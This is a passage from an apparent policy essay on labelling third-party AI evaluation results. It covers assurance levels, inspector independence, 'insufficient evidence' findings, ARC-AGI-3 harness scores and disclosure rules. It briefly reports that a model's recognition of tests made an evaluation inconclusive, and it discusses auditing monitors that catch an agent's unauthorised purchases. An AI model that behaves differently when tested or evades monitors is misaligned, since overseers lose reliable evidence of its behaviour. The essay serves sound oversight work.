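Redactions could also expire. OpenAI's looser excerpt already ends most confidentiality after two years, but it exempts trade secrets, which may be what readers most want to see. A developer and an evaluator could instead agree to reconsider every redaction after a year. AI changes so quickly that many of the secrets would be out of date by then, and publishing them would let readers check whether the evaluator's judgement had been sound.

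For the flight agent, the evaluator could print this above its summary: "The developer read this report ten days before publication and could require redactions to protect customer data, but could not block the report. The developer pointed out two scoring errors, and we rechecked all 100 bookings. It removed three passages, all passengers' names. We do not think their removal misleads readers."

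## Wording the label on a result

The flight agent's evaluator now has several notes to print beside its score, and most people will skip them. They are more likely to read a label that briefly states, in standard wording, who set the method, who ran the test and what the result supports. Accountants and inspectors already use standard labels, and researchers have proposed some for AI. These schemes grade how thoroughly an examiner looked or how independent it is of the company. Both are useful to know, but an examiner can get a good grade under any of the schemes while using the developer's method.

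### Limited and reasonable assurance

In accounting, the label depends on how much risk of error the accountant has accepted. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the Malaysian edition of an international standard, covers assurance on subjects other than past financial accounts. For reasonable assurance, accountants do enough work to make the risk of accepting a materially false claim acceptably low, and then give an opinion. For limited assurance, they do less work and accept a higher risk. They report only whether anything has come to their attention that makes them believe the claim is materially wrong. (Agreed-upon procedures carry neither label, because the accountant draws no conclusion.)

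Suppose the flight agent's developer claims 94 correct bookings out of 100 and asks an accountant to examine the claim. With reasonable assurance, the accountant could write, "In our opinion, the developer's figure is correct in all material respects." With limited assurance, the accountant could write, "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the figure is materially wrong." Few people outside the profession would notice much difference, but an accountant who had hardly looked could truthfully write the limited version. The standard therefore requires enough work to raise readers' confidence by a "clearly more than inconsequential" amount, and leaves the accountant to judge what amount qualifies.

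The label would be much more useful with the number of bookings checked beside it. If six of the 94 claimed successes were really failures, the true score was 88 and the agent missed its pass mark of 90. An accountant who checked 10 of the 94 at random would have about a 50% chance of finding none of the six, while one who checked 50 would have less than a 1% chance.

The standard also sorts engagements by who did the measuring. In an attestation engagement, the accountant checks someone else's measurements, while in a direct engagement the accountant does the measuring. An accountant who measures directly may still use someone else's criteria, so this distinction is similar to the one between developer-specified and evaluator-designed protocols but not the same. For example, an outside firm that ran the developer's 100 return trips and marked them by the developer's rules could correctly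 call its work direct.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* adapts assurance to AI companies by proposing four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rise with the auditor's time, access and willingness to doubt the company.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the label asserts | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests one system for a few weeks to a few months, mostly from the outside, and largely trusts what the company says | The auditor found no glaring problem with that system | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
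| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months on one or more systems and on company practices, with partial access to model internals, internal documents and interviews with staff | The conclusion rests mainly on evidence the auditor gathered | Problems in whatever the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Monitors the whole company for years, with full access to its models and authority to examine anything | The conclusion is very likely true, and most concealment would have come to light | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties |
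| AAL-4, very high | Verifies continuously, with checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | The conclusion holds even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody designing the checks had thought of |

In January 2026, the paper described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. According to the paper, AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible but might become so during 2027 with enough investment. Its very uncertain cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4.

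An AAL measures confidence in a conclusion, whether the conclusion is favorable or not. An auditor could reach AAL-3 and report that a company's safeguards are very poor. "Assessed at AAL-2" therefore doesn't show that a company did well, and a label should always give the conclusion with the level.

The levels also don't show who set the method. The paper's example of an AAL-2 conclusion begins, "We independently reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations". An auditor who reproduces the company's evaluations has used the company's tasks and scoring, so "independently" can only mean that the auditor ran them. AAL-2 also includes attacks that go beyond standard tests, and the paper says elsewhere that auditors should be free to choose their own metrics and success criteria. So a reader who sees only "AAL-2" can't tell whether a particular number came from the auditor's test or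 the company's.

Each level also combines requirements that an evaluation may meet only in part. AAL-3, for instance, requires that someone other than the company pay the auditor. METR meets that condition, but its time-horizon evaluations can take as little as one to two weeks, which is short even for AAL-1. Assigning such a test a single level would therefore misrepresent either its funding or its duration.

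Some of the names are confusing too. The paper calls AAL-1 "limited assurance", although it concedes that such work would not count as an audit under some other fields' standards. An evaluator that has not followed the accounting standard should write "AAL-1" instead. AAL-1 also looks much like AL1, the lowest of the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed in the same month. However, AAL-1 includes the model's token probabilities, which Charnock and colleagues place in AL2.

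### Inspection bodies of Type A, B and C

Organisations that inspect things like lifts and pressure vessels have a label that describes only their independence. PJLA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2012-Inspection Body Working Document* (2023), a checklist from an accreditation body, lists the three types in the 2012 edition of the international standard. A Type A body is a third party. A Type B body is a separate part of a company that makes, supplies or uses the items inspected, and it inspects only for that company. A Type C body also belongs to such a company, but it need not be a separate part and may also inspect for outsiders. A developer's internal testing team would be roughly Type B if it were a separate unit.

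In March 2026, ISO (2026) replaced the three types with two, Type A and Type non-A, to reduce ambiguity. According to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, inspection bodies have three years to move to the new edition, so the old letters may remain in use until 2029. Anyone who uses them for AI should name the edition. Unlike the old letters, "non-A" doesn't show whether an in-house inspector also sells its services to others.

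ILAC's *Application of ISO/IEC 17020:2012 for the Accreditation of Inspection Bodies* (2020), which covers the 2012 edition, explains that an inspector either meets the central conditions for Type A or doesn't, and cannot make up for a failure with extra precautions. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) gives the 2026 conditions, under which a Type A body and its staff must not design, make, supply, buy, own or use the inspected item or "similar competitive items". OpenAI and Anthropic would both fail when testing each other's models, which seems right. But a literal reading would also exclude nearly every AI evaluator. For example, METR uses AI companies' models in its own research, and UK AISI used OpenAI's Codex to build its attack on GPT-5.5. A version for AI would have to permit ordinary use of the models.

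ILAC has met a similar difficulty in industries where most available experts work with the items they would be inspecting. It suggests Type C as the alternative there, and points out that Type A and Type C bodies must meet the same requirements for impartiality and competence. The final draft of the new edition, ISO's *Conformity assessment*, also applies its impartiality requirements equally to both types. So "non-A" means that the inspector has ties it must manage, and shouldn't be read as "biased".

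Type A status also does not mean that an inspector is unbiased. ILAC states that meeting the conditions removes only certain risks to impartiality, and that the inspector still has to identify and deal with the rest. The conditions cover ownership, shared directors and contractual control, but they do not list ordinary fees, so a Type A inspector may depend heavily on one customer's business.

Readers also can't tell from the type where the requirements came from. ISO allows inspectors to check an item against a regulation, a published standard, a contract or a company's internal specification. A Type A inspector could therefore be entirely independent of a lift's manufacturer and still check the lift against the manufacturer's own specification of a safe lift. An evaluator that takes no money from an AI developer but runs the developer's test is in the same position.

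### "Insufficient evidence" as a finding

Evaluators need a label for checks on which they couldn't reach a conclusion. Suppose an evaluator plans ten checks of the flight agent's safeguards, and the agent would pass seven and fail three. The developer withholds the records needed for those three. If the evaluator reports only completed checks, the agent has "passed all seven", and the developer has raised its score from 70% to 100% by withholding the records.

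In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed that a well-supported finding of "insufficient evidence" should be a valid evaluation result, so that developers cannot get a pass by withholding information. The report would list separately what passed, what failed and what the evaluator could not assess. For the flight agent, it would show seven passed, none failed and three not assessed.

The condition "well-supported" matters because an evaluator that wants to avoid offending a developer might report "insufficient evidence" instead of "failed" even when it has seen enough to decide. Kalkar and colleagues propose that before testing begins, evaluators write down the evidence they need, and that they record any later request and the reason for it. An outsider could then check whether the missing evidence was necessary.

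The label should also give the reason for the gap, because the developer isn't always at fault. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency failed to give the state's auditor credible, complete and timely data about its algorithm. The agency depended on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, to answer its data requests. The labels "the developer refused", "another company holds the records" and "nobody kept records" would all mean that the auditor had no evidence, but a reader would blame different people for each.

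The idea has precedents. If accountants can't obtain the assurance they were aiming for and a qualified conclusion would not be enough, the accounting standard requires them to disclaim a conclusion or withdraw. Apollo similarly declined to draw a conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, although the obstacle there was that the model recognised the tests. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) grades a whole AI system on a four-point scale, with "Inadequate access to perform the evaluation" at the bottom. That gives developers a strong reason to provide access. But it also ranks a system that the evaluator couldn't examine below one found to be substandard, and readers may assume that the lowest grade means the worst system. The separate finding that Kalkar and colleagues propose avoids this problem.

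Their proposal still gives developers an incentive to withhold evidence, because a developer that expects to fail would usually prefer a label of "insufficient evidence" to a failing one. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a harsher remedy, in which auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. This is sensible when the company has no plausible excuse, but when it has a real security concern, an adverse inference could make a reasonable precaution look like evidence of danger.

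People using the result may not need to distinguish a failed check from one the evaluator could not carry out. An airline that requires all ten safeguards to work should not buy the agent yet, whether three checks failed or the evaluator could not carry them out.

### An invented example with two scores

In this invented example, a developer writes 40 hacking tasks and announces, before anyone runs them, that the model passes if it scores below 50%. A label has to make that direction clear, because for an ability that customers want, such as booking flights, a pass would mean scoring above the mark. An evaluator that takes no money from the developer then runs all the tasks twice on the model's 3 March snapshot, with the safeguards off and one attempt at each task in each run.

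In the developer's set-up, which has a simple harness and a limit of 2 million tokens per attempt, the model solves 12 of the 40 tasks (30%, with a 95% interval of about 18% to 45%). In the evaluator's set-up, which has a better harness and a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt, it solves 21 (52.5%, with a 95% interval of about 38% to 67%). The evaluator reads the transcripts of the successful runs and finds no cheating.

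The label "Independently tested: passed, with a score well below the danger level" would be misleading for the lower score, even though it contains no false number. "Independently" applies only to the evaluator's funding and who ran the test, because the developer chose the tasks, set-up and pass mark. "Danger level" presents a number the developer chose as a fact about the world.

A sound label would be: "In the developer's set-up, the model solved 12 of the developer's 40 hacking tasks (30%, 95% interval 18–45%), below the developer's mark of 50%. We ran the test but did not choose the method. The result does not show what the model could do in a stronger set-up." This label keeps the good news, which the data support. A model with a true success rate of 50% would solve 12 or fewer of the 40 tasks less than 1% of the time, so in this set-up the tested model is almost certainly below the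 mark on tasks like these. The rest of the label is there to keep readers from extending that result to other set-ups.

The higher score is just as easy to misuse. "Independent evaluator confirms dangerous hacking ability" would get more attention than the result deserves. The model solved 21 tasks, only one more than half, and a model with a true success rate of 50% would solve at least that many about 44% of the time. Whether the ability is dangerous also depends on what the tasks involve, which the score doesn't show.

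A sound label for this result would be: "In our set-up, the model solved 21 of the developer's 40 hacking tasks (52.5%, 95% interval 38–67%). It did not pass, because the developer's rule requires a score below 50%. The test is too small to show whether its long-run success rate is above or below 50%." This label reports the failure without exaggerating it, and the phrases "in our set-up" and "the developer's 40 hacking tasks" show that the protocol was mixed.

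Printing either label alone would still leave out half of what the evaluator knows. A joint statement could read:

> With its safeguards off, the 3 March snapshot solved 12 of 40 hacking tasks in the developer's set-up (30%, 95% interval 18–45%) and 21 of the same 40 in ours (52.5%, 38–67%). The developer wrote the tasks and set the pass mark (a score below 50%) before either run. We fixed our set-up before seeing any scores, and the developer did not pay us. The model solved 11 tasks only in our set-up and two only in the developer's, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap. It passed in the developer's set-up and failed in ours, though our score is too close to the mark to show that the model's long-run rate is above 50%. The developer's result is not good evidence that the model would stay below the mark in a stronger set-up. We express no view on whether 50% is the right mark.

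| Clause | Why the statement needs it |
|---|---|
| "With its safeguards off, the 3 March snapshot" | The public may get a later version, with safeguards that block some of these attacks. |
| Both scores, on "the same 40" | With one score missing, whoever chose the other would have chosen the answer. Using the same tasks rules out the explanation that one set was easier. |
| The two intervals | Forty tasks are few, and "52.5%" looks more precise than it is. |
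| "The developer wrote the tasks and set the pass mark ... before either run" | Neither result is wholly the evaluator's, and the developer did not move the mark to suit a score. |
| "We fixed our set-up before seeing any scores" | An evaluator that kept improving its harness until the score crossed 50% would be selecting its result too. |
| "11 tasks only in our set-up and two only in the developer's" | If the set-ups were equally good, a split at least this uneven among 13 tasks would happen about once in 45 times. |
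| "It passed in the developer's set-up but not in ours" | Readers want the verdict, and they need to know that it depends on the set-up. |
| "too close to the mark" | Without this, readers would take one task above half as proof of a rate above 50%. |
| "not good evidence that the model would stay below the mark" | This is the practical conclusion, and a reader might not draw it from the numbers alone. |
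| "no view on whether 50% is the right mark" | An evaluator that uses a developer's mark without comment seems to endorse it. |
| "The developer did not pay us" | Readers should know this, but it comes last because it shows nothing about the quality of the test. |

The evaluator should not combine the results into "23 of 40 tasks solved". That figure is correct, but it is based on two attempts at each task, and the developer set the pass mark for a single attempt.

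More testing would not easily settle whether the model's true rate in the evaluator's set-up is above 50%, because if the score stayed at 52.5%, the evaluator would need about 1,500 tasks before the interval excluded 50%. The developer could have avoided this problem with a stricter rule that the whole interval must lie below 50%. With 40 tasks, the model could then solve at most 13 and still pass, so it would pass in the developer's set-up and fail in the evaluator's. Nobody would need to prove that its true rate was above 50%, which is appropriate for a dangerous ability because a pass should require evidence that the rate is below the threshold.

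### One grade or several statements

The existing schemes would all label the two invented results the same way. Both would be AAL-1 if the evaluator spent three weeks on the work and had the usual outside access. The evaluator's independence type would also be the same, because the same organisation did the same kind of inspection. A developer could truthfully print the grade beside the 30% figure and leave readers to assume that the grade covered the method.

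A new grade that combined funding, access and method would have a similar problem. Suppose it averaged marks out of ten for each. An evaluator with no financial ties (10) and good access (8) that ran the developer's test unchanged (0) would get a 6. So would an evaluator with moderate ties, moderate access and a partly original method (6 for each). For someone deciding whether a model is safe to release, the first evaluator's use of the developer's test is probably the most important fact about either evaluation, but the average hides it because the high mark for funding helps offset the zero for method.

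A single grade still has advantages, because people can quickly understand and remember it, and a buyer can write a minimum grade into a contract. The joint statement is about 145 words long, and a busy procurement officer may stop reading at the first percentage. An officer who stops there would have learned more from a crude grade. Kim and colleagues tried their framework on two real AI systems and interviewed six experts about it, but they tested whether assessors could use it, not whether readers would understand the final grade.

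On balance, separate statements are better, provided they are very short and always come in the same order. The label for the lower score could read "Method: developer's. Run by: outside evaluator, unpaid. Supports: below 50% on these tasks in this set-up only." That takes about five seconds to read, and the borrowed method comes first. The joint statement can go directly underneath. Kalkar and colleagues propose a public statement with required sections for the boundaries of the evaluation, the overall result and its limitations. It would need only one more section, for who chose the method.

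Labels should also specify what was independent, rather than use "independent" as general praise. Meeting AEF-1 could be the minimum condition for using the word at all, but "independently funded", "independently run" and "independently designed" are barely longer, and readers can check each claim.

Grades can still be useful within the separate statements. An AAL conveniently summarises how deeply an auditor examined a company, and an inspection type could summarise the auditor's organisational ties. A buyer could then require AAL-2 and, separately, tests that the developer did not design.

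## Keeping the label attached when others repeat the result

Most people who hear about the flight agent's tests will never read the evaluator's report. They will see a sentence in the developer's system card, a row on a leaderboard or a news headline, each with less room for the label than the one before. In this invented example, the agent's easy test and hard test are eventually reported as if they were the same test.

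| Where | What people read | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's report | "The agent completed 51 of our 100 bookings in all three attempts. We saw no unauthorised purchases in 300 attempts. The developer refused to let us read the agent's reasoning." | Nothing important |
| System card | "An external evaluator saw no unauthorised purchases in 300 attempts. In our standard test, the agent completed 94 of 100 bookings." | The evaluator's name, the score of 51 and the refusal |
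| Leaderboard | "Flight agent: 94%" | Who wrote the bookings, and that they were all simple return trips |
| News headline | "Independent testers find AI agent gets 94% of flight bookings right" | That the evaluator who designed its own test got 51 |

Only the headline is misleading. The journalist linked the external evaluator mentioned in the system card to the score on the leaderboard, and neither page included a warning against doing so.

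According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, system cards often omit the method of an outside test or even the evaluator's name. Developers can be just as brief about their own tests. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, looked up an internal hallucination test in the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They found "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items, which is one of the basic facts to report under the STREAM standard.

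### The two scores of GPT-6.2 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% in one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

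The adaptation began with OpenAI, whose earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. In July, OpenAI blamed the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI rebuilt it on its own programming interface so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old moves instead of losing them. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded that its official scores used a standard approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair.

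By September ARC Prize was using both approaches. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% in the "Standard harness" and 99.9% in the "Provider Adapter harness". According to ARC Prize's testing policy, the adapter "uses provider-designed context-management features". So OpenAI designed the features and showed how much they helped, while ARC Prize decided to adopt them and ran the tests. A record of who decided what would list both organisations for the harness and note that ARC Prize made the final decision.

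Both scores are therefore third-party results. The standard harness compares models on the same minimal interface, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it, which is closer to what a customer gets.

ARC Prize promises in its policy to report the two kinds of result separately and label them clearly. But its *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in the same column, headed only "ARC-AGI-3". The GPT-5.6 score is from the standard harness. A reader would see a rise of 92 points in about four months, but roughly 30 of those points came from changing the harness. A note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that results may come from either harness, but readers of the summary table would have to look for it there.

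In September, many news outlets made the same comparison, setting GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, according to TNW, which admits that its own launch coverage did so too. The fair comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

Other writers kept the label. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, and EconoTimes (2026) both put the two results in the headline. Coverage of GPT-6.2's perfect score was similarly split. The headline and summary of TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) give the 100% score without mentioning the set-up, while Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, adds "but only with a special test setup".

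People who repeat a result can also keep its label but get it slightly wrong. The blogger Simon Willison gave both of GPT-6 Astra's scores but called the adapter "OpenAI's custom" harness, and TNW also describes it as OpenAI's. Readers could easily conclude that OpenAI had tested its own model.

The reasoning setting got less attention than the harness. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six settings, and in the adapter it scored 98.6% at the highest setting and 99.9% at a lower one. According to TNW, OpenAI gave the score as 98.6% in the draft announcement it sent to journalists and as 99.99% in the published version. OpenAI seems to have replaced the score from the highest setting with the best of the six. This hardly matters here because all six were above 96%, but on a test with more variable scores, the same switch could raise the reported score a lot.

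An outlet that repeats a result without its qualifications can also misstate it in a way that hurts the developer. OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that Astra scored 5.5 points higher at about 5% of Fable's estimated cost per task. It also reports that Fable ran at its maximum reasoning setting while Astra did not, and that Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks. CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades* omits those details and says that Astra was "5% less expensive per task". If Fable cost $100 per task, Astra would cost $95 by CoinGape's account, but about $5 by IBTimes UK's.

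### What Evaluation Cards record

Reuel and colleagues measured how often such details go missing. Their June 2026 paper describes Evaluation Cards, a public website that collects published results and shows what each one leaves out. It covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. (The abstract gives 101,843 results and the main text 101,955, so a number can change even within one paper.)

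For each result, the site combines information about the benchmark, the test run and the model in a schema, a fixed list of fields. It also traces each score to exactly what was measured. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced part of a test called MATH-500, as reported by the firm Artificial Analysis. The site then computes four signals.

| Signal | What it tells the reader | What the study found |
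|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the basic settings needed to rerun the test are public | 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one |
| Completeness | How much of the 28-field schema has been filled in | The median benchmark had 10.7% |
| Provenance | Who reported the result, and what known risks the benchmark carries | For 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result |
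| Comparability | Whether scores from different set-ups or organisations agree | In 94 of 181 groups where several organisations reported the same metric, scores differed by more than 5% |

The fields for the test's plan and limits were empty for every agent test. UK AISI's experiments with token budgets showed that such limits can greatly change a score.

Developers' own results had the least documentation. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had published a score. On average, the outsiders' results filled only 16.6% of the basic reproducibility fields, and the developers' filled 0.0%. The comparison is fair in that it covers the same models and benchmarks, but the site gathers results by converting files, copying leaderboards and accepting contributions, so some blanks may mean that nobody copied a setting the developer had published elsewhere.

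The disagreement between organisations is harder to interpret, because the 5% threshold ignores chance. If two organisations run the same 100-task test on a model with an even chance of solving each task, their scores will differ by more than five points about 44% of the time through luck alone. The study shows that readers, who nearly always see only one score, shouldn't assume that a second organisation would get the same one, but it doesn't show that half of these organisations made a mistake or chose a flattering set-up.

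More encouragingly, the developer was the only one to report a result for just 0.8% of the pairs involving safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% of those involving agent benchmarks. The 0.8% figure can't include safety tests that a developer ran but never published.

The EvalEval Coalition, the group of researchers behind the site, has published its rules for displaying results. It keeps developers' and outsiders' results visibly apart, and when both have tested the same model on the same benchmark, it shows their results in separate rows. Every number links to a specific document, with a line reference. If a developer hasn't published a score, the coalition leaves the cell empty rather than estimating the figure. People can report errors in each record.

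The coalition treats a published result as a claim and an empty field as "a claim not made". If the flight agent's developer never gave a token limit, the card would show a gap, and readers would know not to assume a sensible limit. The site's default view describes such gaps in plain language, for example "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Reuel and colleagues added this view because the policy people they interviewed had little time for technical details. The site gives no grades, so readers decide how much a gap matters.

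These rules would have prevented the worst of the confusion in the flight agent's headline, since the 94 and the 51 would have stayed in separate rows. They help less with mixed protocols. The site records whether a result is first-party, third-party or collaborative, as stated by whoever reports it. ARC Prize ran GPT-6.2 Astra in both harnesses, so both scores could truthfully be labelled third-party. The harness field would distinguish them if somebody filled it in, but a field for who chose the method would be better.

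### Terms for the developer's summary

An evaluator can't control how newspapers report its results, but it can set conditions for the developer's summary before agreeing to do the test. The public terms that Anthropic and OpenAI offered evaluators in the autumn mainly concern what the evaluator may publish. Agreements should also cover what the developer may say about the evaluator's work.

The most useful condition is that the evaluator must approve every passage in which the developer describes the evaluator's test. This includes charts and launch posts, because more people see those than read the system card. Apollo had some of this influence when it co-wrote the statement about its inconclusive tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

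An evaluator's approval is difficult to arrange in the last hours before a launch. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune, according to TNW, that the model version, harness and grading may all still be changing then. An evaluator that gets the final text an hour before publication can't check it properly. The evaluator would do better to write a short label in advance and have the developer agree to print it unchanged beside any score the developer cites. The developer could still state any disagreement below the label in its own words.

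Linking to the full report takes the developer almost no effort, so refusing to do it would be a bad sign. The link should appear next to the score and lead to the version of the report that the developer is citing. Links mostly help people who were going to check anyway, though. ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on the day of the launch, and the unfair comparison still spread.

The evaluator also needs the right to correct the developer publicly without asking permission. Under a contract like the one OpenAI excerpted in 2025, an evaluator might need written approval to reveal the part of a finding that the developer left out. A better clause would be: "If the developer refers publicly to this evaluation, the evaluator may publish any facts needed to correct or complete the reference, except details that would help an attacker." This would make selective quotation risky for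 the developer, because quoting only the favorable part of a finding would let the evaluator publish the rest.

The developer should correct its own page as well, and show that it has done so. Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication. The model's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score listed for a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. There may have been good reasons for all of these changes, and some of them favoured Anthropic. Chen suggests that companies should have to say what changed whenever they revise a published figure, which seems a reasonable minimum.

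ARC Prize already has some power over how developers use its results. Developers may display its badge only if it has verified their results, and only beside the verified score. If it finds that someone has manipulated a result, it can remove the result, announce the removal and bar them from future tests. But its badge guidelines don't require anyone to name the harness, so a developer could follow them and still put the badge beside a bare "100%".

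Adding that requirement would be easy. ARC Prize could also give the two conditions different names, such as "ARC-AGI-3 Standard" and "ARC-AGI-3 Adapter", and give each a column in its summary table. A journalist who copied the name of the test would then also copy the most important part of the label.

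## What laws and official codes require

AEF-1 and ARC Prize's badge rules are voluntary. Governments have begun to write their own rules on outside testing, but as of early December 2026 none of the laws, codes or pledges they have adopted expressly requires a report to state who set the protocol. Most don't require an outsider to test the model. Some provide for an audit, in which an outsider checks the developer's safety controls or whether it kept its own promises, and others only require the developer to disclose how involved outsiders were.

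| Instrument and status | Must an outsider test the model? | Who chooses the method? | Required disclosure about independence | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice: voluntary, but a way to comply with a binding law | Yes, with two exemptions | Not stated | Why the developer chose the evaluator (to the regulator) | A summary of the developer's report, where needed |
| White House testing framework, June 2026: voluntary | Only if the developer submits its model to the government | The government, partly in secret | None stated | None stated |
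| White House accord, September 2026: voluntary | No; an auditor checks the developer's controls | Not stated | None stated | None stated |
| California's 2025 transparency law (in force) and New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | The developer | How far outside evaluators were involved | The developer's framework and summaries of its tests |
| Illinois's safety act: enacted, audits from 2028 | No; an auditor checks compliance | The auditor, but the developer writes the framework | The auditors' conflicts of interest | A summary and a redacted report |
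| California's SB 813: enacted, criteria due by 2028 | No | The evaluator | Relevant changes in the evaluator's funding or governance | None directly; evaluators report to the state |
| California's AB 1405: enacted, register due by 2029 | No | Not stated | A signed statement that the audit followed the law | A register of auditors |

### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act legally requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and to reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with building weapons. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is one way to comply. Its chairs call it a voluntary tool in a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, so a developer can decline to sign and show compliance another way.

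A developer that signs the safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its model, with two exemptions. One is for a model that is about as safe as another that has already been through the process, which the developer shows partly by comparing benchmark scores. The choice of benchmark therefore matters even when no outsider is involved. If the old and new versions of the flight agent both get 94 out of 100 simple return trips right, the comparison can't show whether the new one has become much better at something dangerous.

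The other exemption applies when a developer has made reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator but failed. This could happen fairly often, because there are only a few dozen evaluators worldwide.

According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must give evaluators "adequate" access, which may include access to the model's activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Much of this would count as white-box access. But the developer makes the initial judgement about what access a particular test needs.

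The developer sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report has to describe the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation, and the access and resources that outside evaluators received. It must also include the evaluators' own reports where confidentiality allows, and the developer's reasons for choosing those evaluators or for using none. The AI Office will then know what the test consisted of, but not necessarily whether the developer or the evaluator designed it, though it can ask. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

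The Commission can also test models itself, a power it gained on 2 August 2026. It then controls the method, provided it has access to the model's internals. Draft rules would let it demand model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the hosting infrastructure and every level of access the developer's own employees have. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed this proposal in April, arguing that some systemic risks don't show up when testers can only send prompts and read answers.

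The AI Office is also working out which outside evaluators count as qualified and independent. At a workshop in July, it showed experts from 19 organisations a proposal for scoring evaluators, and in October it published a report on the workshop. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says that evaluators should have expertise in the risk they are testing and be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". Participants were broadly positive about the proposal but asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. The report gives the AI Office's current views, which may change.

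"Operational influence" could be the most useful of the three phrases, depending on how the AI Office interprets it. If it covers a developer supplying the tasks and the pass mark, an evaluator that runs the developer's test would lose points for independence. If it covers only day-to-day management, an evaluator could get full marks for independence while only running the developer's test of 100 return trips.

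### Federal pledges and bills in the United States

No federal law requires outside testing of frontier models. In June, President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary framework under which the government tests models before release. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed up to 90 days. A classified process sets the benchmarks for hacking ability and the threshold at which the framework covers a model.

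Under this arrangement, the developer doesn't control the method, but the public can't judge it. In a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocates urged the president on 9 September to release the framework, which was still confidential. The government could disclose who chooses the hacking tasks and sets the threshold without publishing the tasks themselves or helping attackers.

The White House accord of 29 September is a one-page voluntary pledge by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on the models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor to assess them, and an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

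The auditor's task is to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection operate properly, rather than what the model can do. Auditors could say they had done this after checks that differ in strictness. For the flight agent, one auditor might confirm that the monitor for unauthorised purchases ran every day without finding out how many purchases it missed. A stricter auditor might plant some unauthorised purchases and count how many the monitor caught.

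The companies have since agreed to a deadline of 31 December 2026 for forming the internal team and hiring the auditor, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have the board committees meet by the same day to review compliance. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they will presumably have to apply.

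The signatories also said they would meet regularly to establish standards, which suggests that the companies being audited will write at least some of the criteria. Crowell & Moring point out that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. The accord states that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law.

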